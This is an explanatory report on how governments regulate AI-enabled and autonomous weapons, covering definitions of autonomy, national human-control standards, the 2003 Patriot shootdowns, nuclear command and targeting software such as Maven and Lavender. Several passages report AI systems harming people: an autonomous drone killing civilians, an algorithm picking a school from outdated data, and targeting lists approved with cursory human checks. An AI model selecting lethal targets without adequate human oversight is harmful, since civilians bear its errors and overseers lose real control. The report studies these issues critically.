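# Government Control of AI-Enabled and Autonomous Weapons

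## What an AI-enabled weapon is and which law already applies

An AI-enabled weapon is any weapon, or any software that directs weapons, that uses artificial intelligence to help find, choose or strike a target. The term covers both a missile that recognizes the outline of a ship and a program that ranks buildings for an air force to bomb. Armed forces already use such weapons. In February 2026 the US military sent LUCAS, an attack drone that navigates to its target by itself and explodes on impact, into its war on Iran, according to RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described growing alarm that September over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

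Governments try to control AI-enabled and autonomous weapons by setting requirements for human control, testing and approving weapons before use, reviewing their legality, writing limits into contracts, licensing exports and negotiating new rules with one another. Each control covers only some systems, and which ones it covers depends largely on definitions, especially the definition of autonomy. Autonomy here means how much of an attack a weapon carries out by itself after a person has switched it on.

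### Degrees of autonomy

Definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, have spread well beyond the US military. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered another update.

The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means attacking it. A weapon that only steers itself to a point somebody chose is therefore not autonomous in this sense. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets an operator stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

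A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may still search for potential targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has picked, time the shot and guide itself to the target on its own. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so another computer program cannot select the targets instead.

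Whether the directive treats a weapon as autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of ships. A type of tank does not qualify. A crew that sends a drone against a column it has seen on the road has selected the targets. If the crew instead sends the drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, the drone selects the targets, and the directive treats it as autonomous.

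Many writers describe human control in terms of a "loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, equates a semi-autonomous weapon with a human "in the loop", an operator-supervised weapon with a human "on the loop", and a fully autonomous weapon with a human "out of the loop". If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, but one with a human on the loop does. The value of supervising such a weapon therefore depends on how many seconds the operator has to react.

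An autonomous weapon does not need AI. In *Target profiles*, a paper for the campaign organization Article 36, Moyes (2020) describes three steps. Sensors produce data, a calculation compares the data with set conditions, and the system applies force if the conditions are met. No person takes part between activation and the use of force. The calculation can be a fixed rule, such as firing at anything that approaches faster than a given speed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and attack enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s and arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

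AI does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) view that AI used for navigation leaves the attack decision with the operator, as long as the operator picks the target and orders the shot. A rule written only for autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the program that ranks buildings, just as one written only for AI would not cover the Harpy.

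### The characterization in the CCW text

A rival description comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In September 2026 its group of governmental experts adopted a non-binding report, whose paragraph 25 characterizes lethal autonomous weapon systems. A December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes them as one or more weapons integrated with other technology into a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening in those tasks. The draft covers such a system even if a human sets the target's parameters. It also covers uses that kill nobody, such as destroying equipment, so the word "lethal" excludes very little.

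Hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how he understood the paragraph. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph, and that the group had considered and decided against wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a formation they have identified. Under his reading, giving a system a category of targets to choose from does not exclude it from the characterization.

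The US definition and the CCW paragraph treat groups of targets in nearly the same way, but they differ on intent. Under the US definition, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers and users *intend* to use it only on targets that people have selected. The CCW paragraph, on the chair's reading, covers whatever a system is *capable* of.

A smaller difference is that the US directive treats identification as part of selection, while the CCW draft lists it as a separate task. According to another United Nations transcript, a delegation at the talks raised the case of a weapon for which people only identify targets and the machine selects and attacks them. If the draft's characterization requires a machine to perform all three tasks, it would not cover that weapon.

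### Four example systems

Four systems show how the definitions work in practice.

A ship's automatic defense gun detects incoming missiles by radar and shoots at them within seconds, while a sailor watches and can stop it. A remotely piloted drone carries a camera and a missile, and its pilot, who may be on another continent, picks the target on a screen and fires. A link-loss drone is a small attack drone whose operator marks a target over a radio link. If jamming cuts the link, onboard software tracks the target and completes the attack. Targeting software combines data from many sources and recommends targets or strikes, which people approve or reject, but it does not fire weapons itself.

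| System | Directive 3000.09 | CCW characterization | Where doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic defense gun | Operator-supervised autonomous | Inside | States may later agree to exclude some types of system |
| Remotely piloted drone | Semi-autonomous | Outside | The directive leaves out munitions that an operator guides manually |
| Link-loss drone | Semi-autonomous, if the operator chose the target before the link failed | Outside if it can only follow that target, inside if it can choose another | Whether a function that software has switched off still counts as a capability |
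| Targeting software | Outside, unless it forms part of a weapon system | Outside while people choose the targets and order the strikes | Software connected directly to weapons |

The gun is a familiar kind of weapon and the plainest case of autonomy. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons like it from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, if they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack and target objects. The gun's defensive purpose makes no difference under the CCW paragraph, because the chair ruled out purpose as a test.

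Automatic flight does not change how the rules treat a remotely piloted drone, as long as the pilot chooses the target and fires. The directive does not apply to a missile that the crew guides by laser until impact.

The link-loss drone is much harder to classify. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. But each drone could correct its flight after losing the signal, use computer vision to identify and prioritize targets, and detonate on impact. If each drone attacked only aircraft from a group its operator had selected, it was semi-autonomous under the US definition. The same vision software might have let it attack a different aircraft on a different airfield. If so, it would fall within the CCW characterization under a test based on capability, regardless of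 what its operators did that day.

Targeting software falls between the categories for another reason. The directive covers only weapon systems, but it lists showing potential targets to operators among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. The same code may therefore be covered when it runs on a launcher but not when it runs in a headquarters. The CCW draft requires a functional integration of weapons and components, which a stand-alone program lacks. Just Security also finds no clear place in the Pentagon's categories for the "agentic warfare" described by the company Scale AI, in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps.

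### Autonomous by capability, semi-autonomous by policy

The central claim in the Just Security article is that a military may field a weapon as semi-autonomous even if the weapon can select and attack targets alone, because doctrine and orders require the crew to approve each target. The claim follows from the word "intended".

The article's main example is the Altius, a family of drones from the US company Anduril. When linked through the company's Lattice software, the drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, so they could plausibly count as autonomous. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which corresponds to the operator-supervised category. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which describes a semi-autonomous weapon. The same drones therefore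 fit three categories, depending on whether one considers their engineering, marketing or reported use. This evidence comes from Anduril, so it is a better guide to how the company describes the drones than to how any unit has used them.

The wording of the directive supports the argument. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it has no mode in which the department intends it to work autonomously. The directive even counts certain homing munitions as semi-autonomous solely because of the tactics used to fire them. These munitions look for their target only after launch, and the crew fires them so that the chosen target is probably the only one in view when the sensor switches on. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it out of an exempt category. But the directive does not require manufacturers to remove the autonomous function,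 so the barrier between a semi-autonomous weapon and an autonomous one can be an order and a software setting.

A test of capability would close that gap but cover too many weapons. Many drones with a camera and a good processor could select targets after a software update, so the test would treat them all alike, even if a person closely directed them. Inspectors would also need to know what the software can do, which its owners have good reason to hide. A test of intention is easier for a ministry to apply to its own weapons, but it is nearly useless for judging anyone else's. For example, a 2021 UN report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

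An attack may not go as its planners honestly intended. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm that a brigade launches against a particular tank formation, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is no longer clear that a person selected those targets. The article argues that the directive needs a tighter definition of "specific target group" but not a complete rewrite.

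### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, covers every category of weapon used in an armed conflict. The CCW experts' draft restates that this law governs all weapons, past, present and future. Three of the law's rules matter most here.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may attack only the latter. A crew may let the ship's gun shoot down an anti-ship missile, but may not leave it on a setting that also fires at passing airliners.
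- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A drone pilot who could destroy one parked supply truck only by bringing down an occupied apartment block must hold fire.
- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan or carry out an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. Before firing, they must check that the vehicle a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van.

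The ice-cream van example comes from *Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. It argues that the duty to verify attaches to the particular object under attack, so knowing that rocket launchers in general are lawful targets is not enough. This is demanding for autonomous weapons because nobody looks at the object once the weapon is active. The commander must either have sensors and software reliable enough to make that check or know beforehand that nothing else in the area could match the target description. With targeting software, the problem arises earlier, when the program proposes a target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, applies the duty separately to each stage of that process.

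People present a special difficulty because a soldier who drops his weapon and surrenders gains protection at once. Al Bayan reports the ICRC's position that recognizing a surrender may require understanding a gesture in its context.

The law binds different states through different texts. Neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which sets out the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in detail. At the September session, Türkiye stated for the record that it accepted the experts' wording only to the extent of its existing obligations. The US military applies these three rules through its own directives and law of war manual, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains.

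The experts' draft says that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a commander or operator may face prosecution for a war crime. These principles don't settle how a court would prove what an individual knew. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security considers it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible for an unlawful strike on something else.

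### Who holds which powers

A defense ministry has the most direct control because it decides which weapons to develop, buy and field, and instructs its forces on how to use them. Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) requires senior officials' approval for most autonomous weapons.

A legislature controls spending and can write limits into law, but the US Congress has so far mostly required information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver.

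An export authority decides whether weapons and components may be sold abroad. The directive sets no special test for foreign sales, which go through the department's existing technology security and disclosure procedures.

A treaty conference can create obligations only for states that accept them. The CCW decides by consensus, so one party can block a proposal that all the others support. Its review conference in November 2026 extended the experts' mandate by two years and, as Anews reported, left open whether the result will be legally binding.

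An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has no vote under Directive 3000.09 and no seat in the working group that advises the officials who vote. An institute's influence lies in what it chooses to examine, which depends on its instructions. A national security mandate is a legal or political instruction for a public body to protect the state from security threats. It gives an institute an obvious reason to test whether a model could help a hostile group build a weapon, but a less obvious reason to look for errors in its own country's military targeting software.

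## Requirements for human control over the use of force

Humanitarian law holds people responsible for attacks but does not specify how closely a person must direct each one. Governments have set their own standards for this, which differ in whom they bind and how much autonomy they allow weapons. None of the five standards in the table requires a person to approve every target.

### Five standards compared

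| Government or alliance | What the standard requires | Who must comply | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons must let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Everyone in the Defense Department who designs, buys, tests or uses the weapon | Binding inside the department, which can rewrite it |
| United Kingdom | "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets" | The Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | Government policy, with compulsory internal rules beneath it |
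| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply" | Member states and NATO's own bodies | Political commitment |
| Japan | No development of lethal weapons that work without human involvement | Research and development projects of the defense ministry | Ministry guidelines |
| China | A ban on a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons | All states that agree to a treaty | Negotiating position |

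U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it neither defines "appropriate" nor sets a minimum. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing, the official interpretation is that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why commanders use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander who studies a valley, chooses a drone and launches it to find its own targets there may therefore have exercised enough judgment.

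The US Department of Defense directive sets more exact requirements for the weapon itself. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, or else end the attack or ask the operator for further input. The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, and must include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed vehicles. Because the directive is an internal order, it gives civilians and foreign governments no right to enforce it.

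The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) states that human involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defenses may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react. Officials decide case by case how much human involvement a weapon needs.

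Because of this flexibility, Britain's best-known pledge, that it has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, is narrower than it sounds. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK government defined such weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. Setting parameters counts as involvement, so a missile that picks its own targets inside an area set by an officer is not "fully autonomous" in the British sense, although Directive 3000.09 would class it as an autonomous weapon. British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the government's willingness to set any limit, but complained in Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* that the policy lacked detail.

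The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 and published in November 2024, bases British policy on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through context-appropriate involvement. Project teams must state where that involvement takes place and who is accountable, and must review both if the use of the system changes. These requirements are compulsory, but a team that cannot comply may adapt them after a risk assessment, and the covering note calls the rules in JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state".

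JSP 936 also sets out who must approve a project. AI that contributes to a physical attack gets special attention, and officials rate its ethical risk. Projects rated critical or severe go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so optimism about the safeguards can also mean that a weapon needs less senior approval.

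Britain also applies its standard to stand-alone targeting software, which the US directive leaves out. In February 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in a written answer that any system that supports targeting requires context-appropriate human involvement (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026).

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI cover every military use of AI, from logistics to missiles. As quoted in The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, the principles call for human responsibility but do not specify that judgment must be human. Allies must be able to show who is accountable for a result, but the wording does not specify when a person must act. NATO cannot punish a member that ignores the principles.

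Japan's defense ministry published its guidelines in June 2025. They apply to research and development, so they take effect earlier in a weapon's life than most of the other standards. Officials sort projects into higher and lower risk according to how the AI affects the weapon's destructive function. Higher-risk projects first go through a legal and policy review, which must confirm that the project will not produce a lethal weapon that works without human involvement. They then go through a technical review. A project that fails should not proceed. The guidelines are not a statute and do little to govern how a commander uses a weapon already in service.

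China instead describes only the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. Its 2022 working paper for the CCW lists five characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal, operates without any human intervention during its whole task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Most analysts read the paper as saying that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. Armies have little reason to want a weapon they cannot stop, so almost no weapons would meet this definition. The paper is also a proposal to other states and is not an order to China's own forces.

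Allies who fight together may apply different standards to the same strike. According to an article in The Cove, Australia adopted a defense AI policy in March 2026 that sets out principles but no operational standard for commanders. The article argues that, in practice, Australian officers serving with a partner follow whichever standard the partner has built into its targeting tool.

### The British debate of 2026

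The Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported on 30 May 2026 that defense ministers were re-examining whether humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. It said some officials wanted human involvement to become optional, but it did not report a decision. In early June, several outlets relayed the story that Britain might let AI choose targets.

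The armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the newspaper that there must be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to remove the human "when required" because adversaries would not observe the same limit. He insisted that his views fitted current policy. Arguably they did fit the 2022 wording, which never required a person to choose each target. Carns noted that some British missiles already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". It would be a real change to drop the requirement for any human involvement, including setting parameters in advance.

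Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions. She warned that removing them could put heavy pressure on the legal rules on responsibility, foreseeability and civilian protection.

In Parliament, Pollard has kept to the existing policy. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026) records that in April 2026, a month before the article, he ruled out autonomous capabilities that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that he restated the requirement in a later answer about negotiations on a new international instrument.

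The requirement therefore stands, but its wording may change. In February 2026 the government began a review of the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems. *The Defence Investment Plan* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), published in June, promised new policy frameworks on dependable AI and on its responsible use. JSP 936 calls for a review at least every two years, and its current version dates from November 2024.

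### Limits in the weapon and in the orders

When nobody approves the individual target, human control consists mainly of limits that people set before launch. Engineers decide what the sensors can recognize and which functions an operator can switch off. In Britain, military lawyers review the weapon, and their findings inform its instructions for use, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*. A commander then chooses the place, time and kind of target, and an operator enters these settings and launches the weapon. JSP 936 requires measures that limit a system's behavior, and describes the possible constraints as "geospatial, temporal, or functional".

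A limit on target type lists the objects that a weapon may attack. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone looks for 47 preset categories of military equipment, and for infantry, according to the Financial Times. Each category has civilian lookalikes, but some have more than others. A weapon that homes only on air-defense radar signals could mistake few civilian objects for targets, while one that attacks trucks could mistake many.

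A limit on area confines the weapon's search to a space that the commander has examined, but it works only if the weapon can determine its own position correctly. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones on their way to a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that, according to one theory within the Latvian military, jamming had disrupted the drones' navigation and they had then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If that theory is right, a limit on area would have protected Latvia only if the drones could also detect that their navigation had failed.

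A limit on duration should end the weapon's search before the commander's information is out of date. A road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by two o'clock. A limit on the number of strikes restricts the damage from a repeated error. A drone that explodes on impact can make only one mistaken attack, but 50 drones with the same software can make the same mistake 50 times. The commander can launch fewer drones, or order a pause after the first strike so that somebody can check the result.

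A person can stop an attack only if they have a working link to the weapon and enough time and information to use it. Without a link, the weapon follows its default behavior. If jamming cuts a weapon off from its operator, the US directive allows it only to end the attack. If a system behaves outside its acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires forces to take it out of use until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

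Some of these limits are easier to remove than others. If a weapon's sensor cannot detect people, an engineer would have to change the hardware to remove that limit. An operator can enlarge the search area in seconds by changing a setting, and a ban on strikes after dark may exist only as an order.

### How the search area changes the risk

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the search area can matter. Suppose a drone searches for a type of military truck in a district with two civilian lookalikes per square kilometer. Its software mistakes 1% of lookalikes for the target. The expected number of wrong attacks is the density of lookalikes, multiplied by the area searched, multiplied by the rate of false matches:

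- Over 10 square kilometers: 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2 wrong attacks per mission.
- Over 1 square kilometer: 2 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.02 wrong attacks per mission.

On average, that is one wrong attack every five missions in the larger area and one every fifty in the smaller. The numbers are invented and rest on the assumptions that the drone examines every lookalike exactly once, the 1% rate holds for each of them, every false match leads to an attack, the drone has enough munitions for all these attacks, no vehicle enters or leaves the area, and nobody intervenes.

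If the drone can strike only once, the expected number of wrong attacks over 10 square kilometers drops slightly, to 0.18 at most. Duration has a larger effect. If the drone circles over the single square kilometer for two hours while six new lookalikes drive in every hour, it examines 14 vehicles instead of 2. The expected number of wrong attacks then rises from 0.02 to 0.14, which cancels most of the benefit of the small area.

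Repeated checks also raise the risk of error. If the software checks each vehicle ten times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, the chance of misidentifying any given vehicle is almost 10%, and the expected number of wrong attacks over 10 square kilometers is about 1.9. Real errors are rarely independent, since software that misidentifies a van once will probably do so again, so the true figure would lie between 0.2 and 1.9.

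The average density can also mislead. A single square kilometer containing a depot with 30 delivery trucks gives an expectation of 0.3, which is higher than the expectation for the whole 10 square kilometers at the average density. Limiting the area therefore protects civilians only if the commander knows what is in it.

Small areas also have a military disadvantage, because a moving target can leave them quickly. A circle of 1 square kilometer has a radius of about 560 meters, and a truck that starts from its center at 30 kilometers an hour leaves it in a little over a minute. In a circle of 10 square kilometers, the same truck needs about three and a half minutes. A smaller area therefore requires more recent information about the target. Commanders will be tempted to widen the search when their information is old, which is also when they know least about who else is there.

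### Supervision and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Supervision seems to offer protection when limits set in advance fail, because a person can still cancel the attack. The US Army's use of its Patriot air-defense system during the invasion of Iraq tested this. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and its crew can authorize each launch or let the system fire automatically.

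On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defense. They had sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, which restricted the crew's access to the wider picture of air traffic. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

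Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written a history of autonomous weapons, writes that commanders ordered the launchers to be ready while the system was in automatic mode. They meant only to prepare, but in that mode the order was enough to start the launch. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot had fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

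The Tornado case is the harder one for anyone who relies on supervision. People were present and had a minute in which they could refuse, but they had no independent source of information that might have contradicted the software. In the F/A-18 case, commanders misunderstood what their own order would do. The current directive tries to prevent this kind of error by requiring controls that show who does what.

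A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also pointed to the large number of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very small error rate could kill friendly pilots. The same calculation was made for trucks in the previous pages, and it applies to any supervised weapon that mostly detects things it should not attack.

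### The argument from speed and jamming

Supporters of looser requirements argue that human approval is becoming impractical because attacks happen too fast for people to judge, and jamming cuts the link through which a person would approve or stop them.

Speed is a convincing argument against requiring human approval of each shot in air and missile defense. A sailor who had to approve every shot at a salvo of hypersonic missiles would lose the ship. Governments accepted this long ago. The British policy cites this case to justify control through preset parameters, and the US directive exempts such defenses from its senior review. The argument is much weaker for a drone that searches for parked vehicles, where an extra minute seldom decides the outcome, although some targets, such as mobile rocket launchers, can fire and leave within minutes.

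Large numbers of drones create a version of the same problem. One of the four tasks of Britain's new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce is to field swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). No operator can judge the camera images of a hundred drones at once, but an operator could still approve a particular group of targets and let the swarm divide them up, as long as the group has not scattered by the time the drones arrive.

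Jamming is a more serious problem. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) linked Russian jamming to the growing ability of drones in Ukraine to choose their own targets. If a drone needs approval in its last seconds of flight, an enemy can defeat it with a radio jammer. One answer is the link-loss drone, whose operator picks the target before the signal is lost. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming but limits their range and can snag or break.

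These solutions fail when the operator has not seen the target before losing contact, for example when a drone flies deep behind the front to look for air-defense launchers. These are the only cases in which jamming forces a choice between letting the machine select a target and giving up the attack. Jamming may also mislead the machine, as the Latvian case suggests, so autonomy can be least reliable when a force most wants it.

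Britain's defense leadership also pointed to adversaries, writing in June 2026 that the country would lose its operational advantage unless it adopted AI faster than its opponents. The government had already told a House of Lords committee, which had urged it to proceed with caution, that potential adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*.

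The Conversation's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025) accepts that competitors may ignore common ethical standards, but denies that this justifies lower standards at home, because ethics also concerns "who we are". A state is also legally bound to spare civilians even when its enemy neglects the same duty. Competitors' disregard for ethical standards does not show that less restrained weapons are better, and the UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2022 that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable".

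There is little evidence on whether human control over weapons reduces or increases civilian harm. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. The same article mentions a US strike on a school in the Iran war, where an algorithm reportedly picked the target from outdated data and human oversight failed to catch the error. One case of each kind cannot show whether weapons are safer with or without human oversight, and no armed force publishes the error rates needed to compare them.

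The need to react quickly and the risk of jamming justify automatic defense against missiles and automatic steering towards a target that a person has chosen. They are a much weaker justification for open-ended searches for targets among civilians, because neither makes the software better at telling a military truck from a civilian van.

### Human decision over nuclear weapons

Governments have committed most explicitly to human decision-making on the use of nuclear weapons. In the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A positive action is a step that somebody must take, so a launch cannot go ahead merely because nobody objected. The provision also says AI should not compromise the checks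 that confirm an order is genuine.

The provision remains law unless Congress repeals it, but its effect is limited. It states a policy using the word "should", bans no particular software and sets no penalty. It also does not change the president's authority to order a launch.

Britain's commitment is similar in scope. Pollard told Parliament in March 2026 that the government will maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however its strategic systems use AI (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). The Lords committee had gone further and asked for a specific prohibition on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but the government answered by pointing to its existing commitment.

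The two positions differ over the information a leader uses to decide. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. If software had filtered the evidence before he saw it, a human would still have made the decision but might have decided differently. The United States, Britain and France addressed this in a joint 2022 paper that promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons.

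China has agreed to a narrower statement. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, and it did not mention warning systems or the information that reaches a leader. It is not a treaty and has no verification procedure. Biden left office two months later, and his successor can abandon the commitment without any formal step.

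## Software that recommends targets for people to approve

Software can influence a decision to use force even when a person makes it. An armed force may require a person to approve every target but let a program select which few hundred buildings, out of many thousands, that person considers.

### From data to strike

The best-documented targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines satellite images, surveillance data and other intelligence in one program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used the system in that war to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

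A strike that begins with such software goes through four steps:

1. The software takes in data, including records of what each known site is.
2. It picks out possible targets and ranks them.
3. A person approves or rejects each one.
4. A separate weapon, such as a cruise missile, receives the coordinates and strikes.

If a record wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, the error can pass through the second step unnoticed. The person in the third step can catch it only by checking another source.

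Armed forces use targeting software mainly because it is fast. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research that found 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US-Israeli campaign in Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month.

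Accounts differ on how many of these targets the software proposed. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that runs inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer approves it.

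### Why rules for autonomous weapons usually miss it

Because a person approves each target, rules for autonomous weapons usually do not cover targeting software, however little thought the person gives the decision.

The rules rarely apply to the weapon that carries out the strike either. A Tomahawk cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer is an ordinary guided weapon, and an unguided bomb has no autonomy at all. But AI can still help choose the target. The Israeli army preferred unguided bombs for attacks on alleged junior militants whom its software had marked, according to a +972 Magazine investigation archived by the AI Incident Database.

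Humanitarian law still applies, including the duty to verify targets, and Britain requires human involvement in any system that supports targeting. But neither humanitarian law nor the British requirement sets a minimum time for the check or lists what the person must look at. Civilians' protection therefore depends heavily on how well that person checks the recommended targets.

### Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza

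The most serious allegations about this step concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described a program called The Gospel in November 2023 and another called Lavender in April 2024. The Gospel marks buildings that the army says militants operate from, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants.

The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in his Lavender investigation that early in the war the army let officers adopt the program's lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. In the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to the investigation, the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes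 marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Conversation, it replied that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The military was describing its rules, so the allegation about what officers did could also be true if they did not follow those rules or if the military counted a very short check as an examination. An Israeli intelligence source had told Middle East Eye that it was "not feasible at all" for a human to review every AI-generated target.

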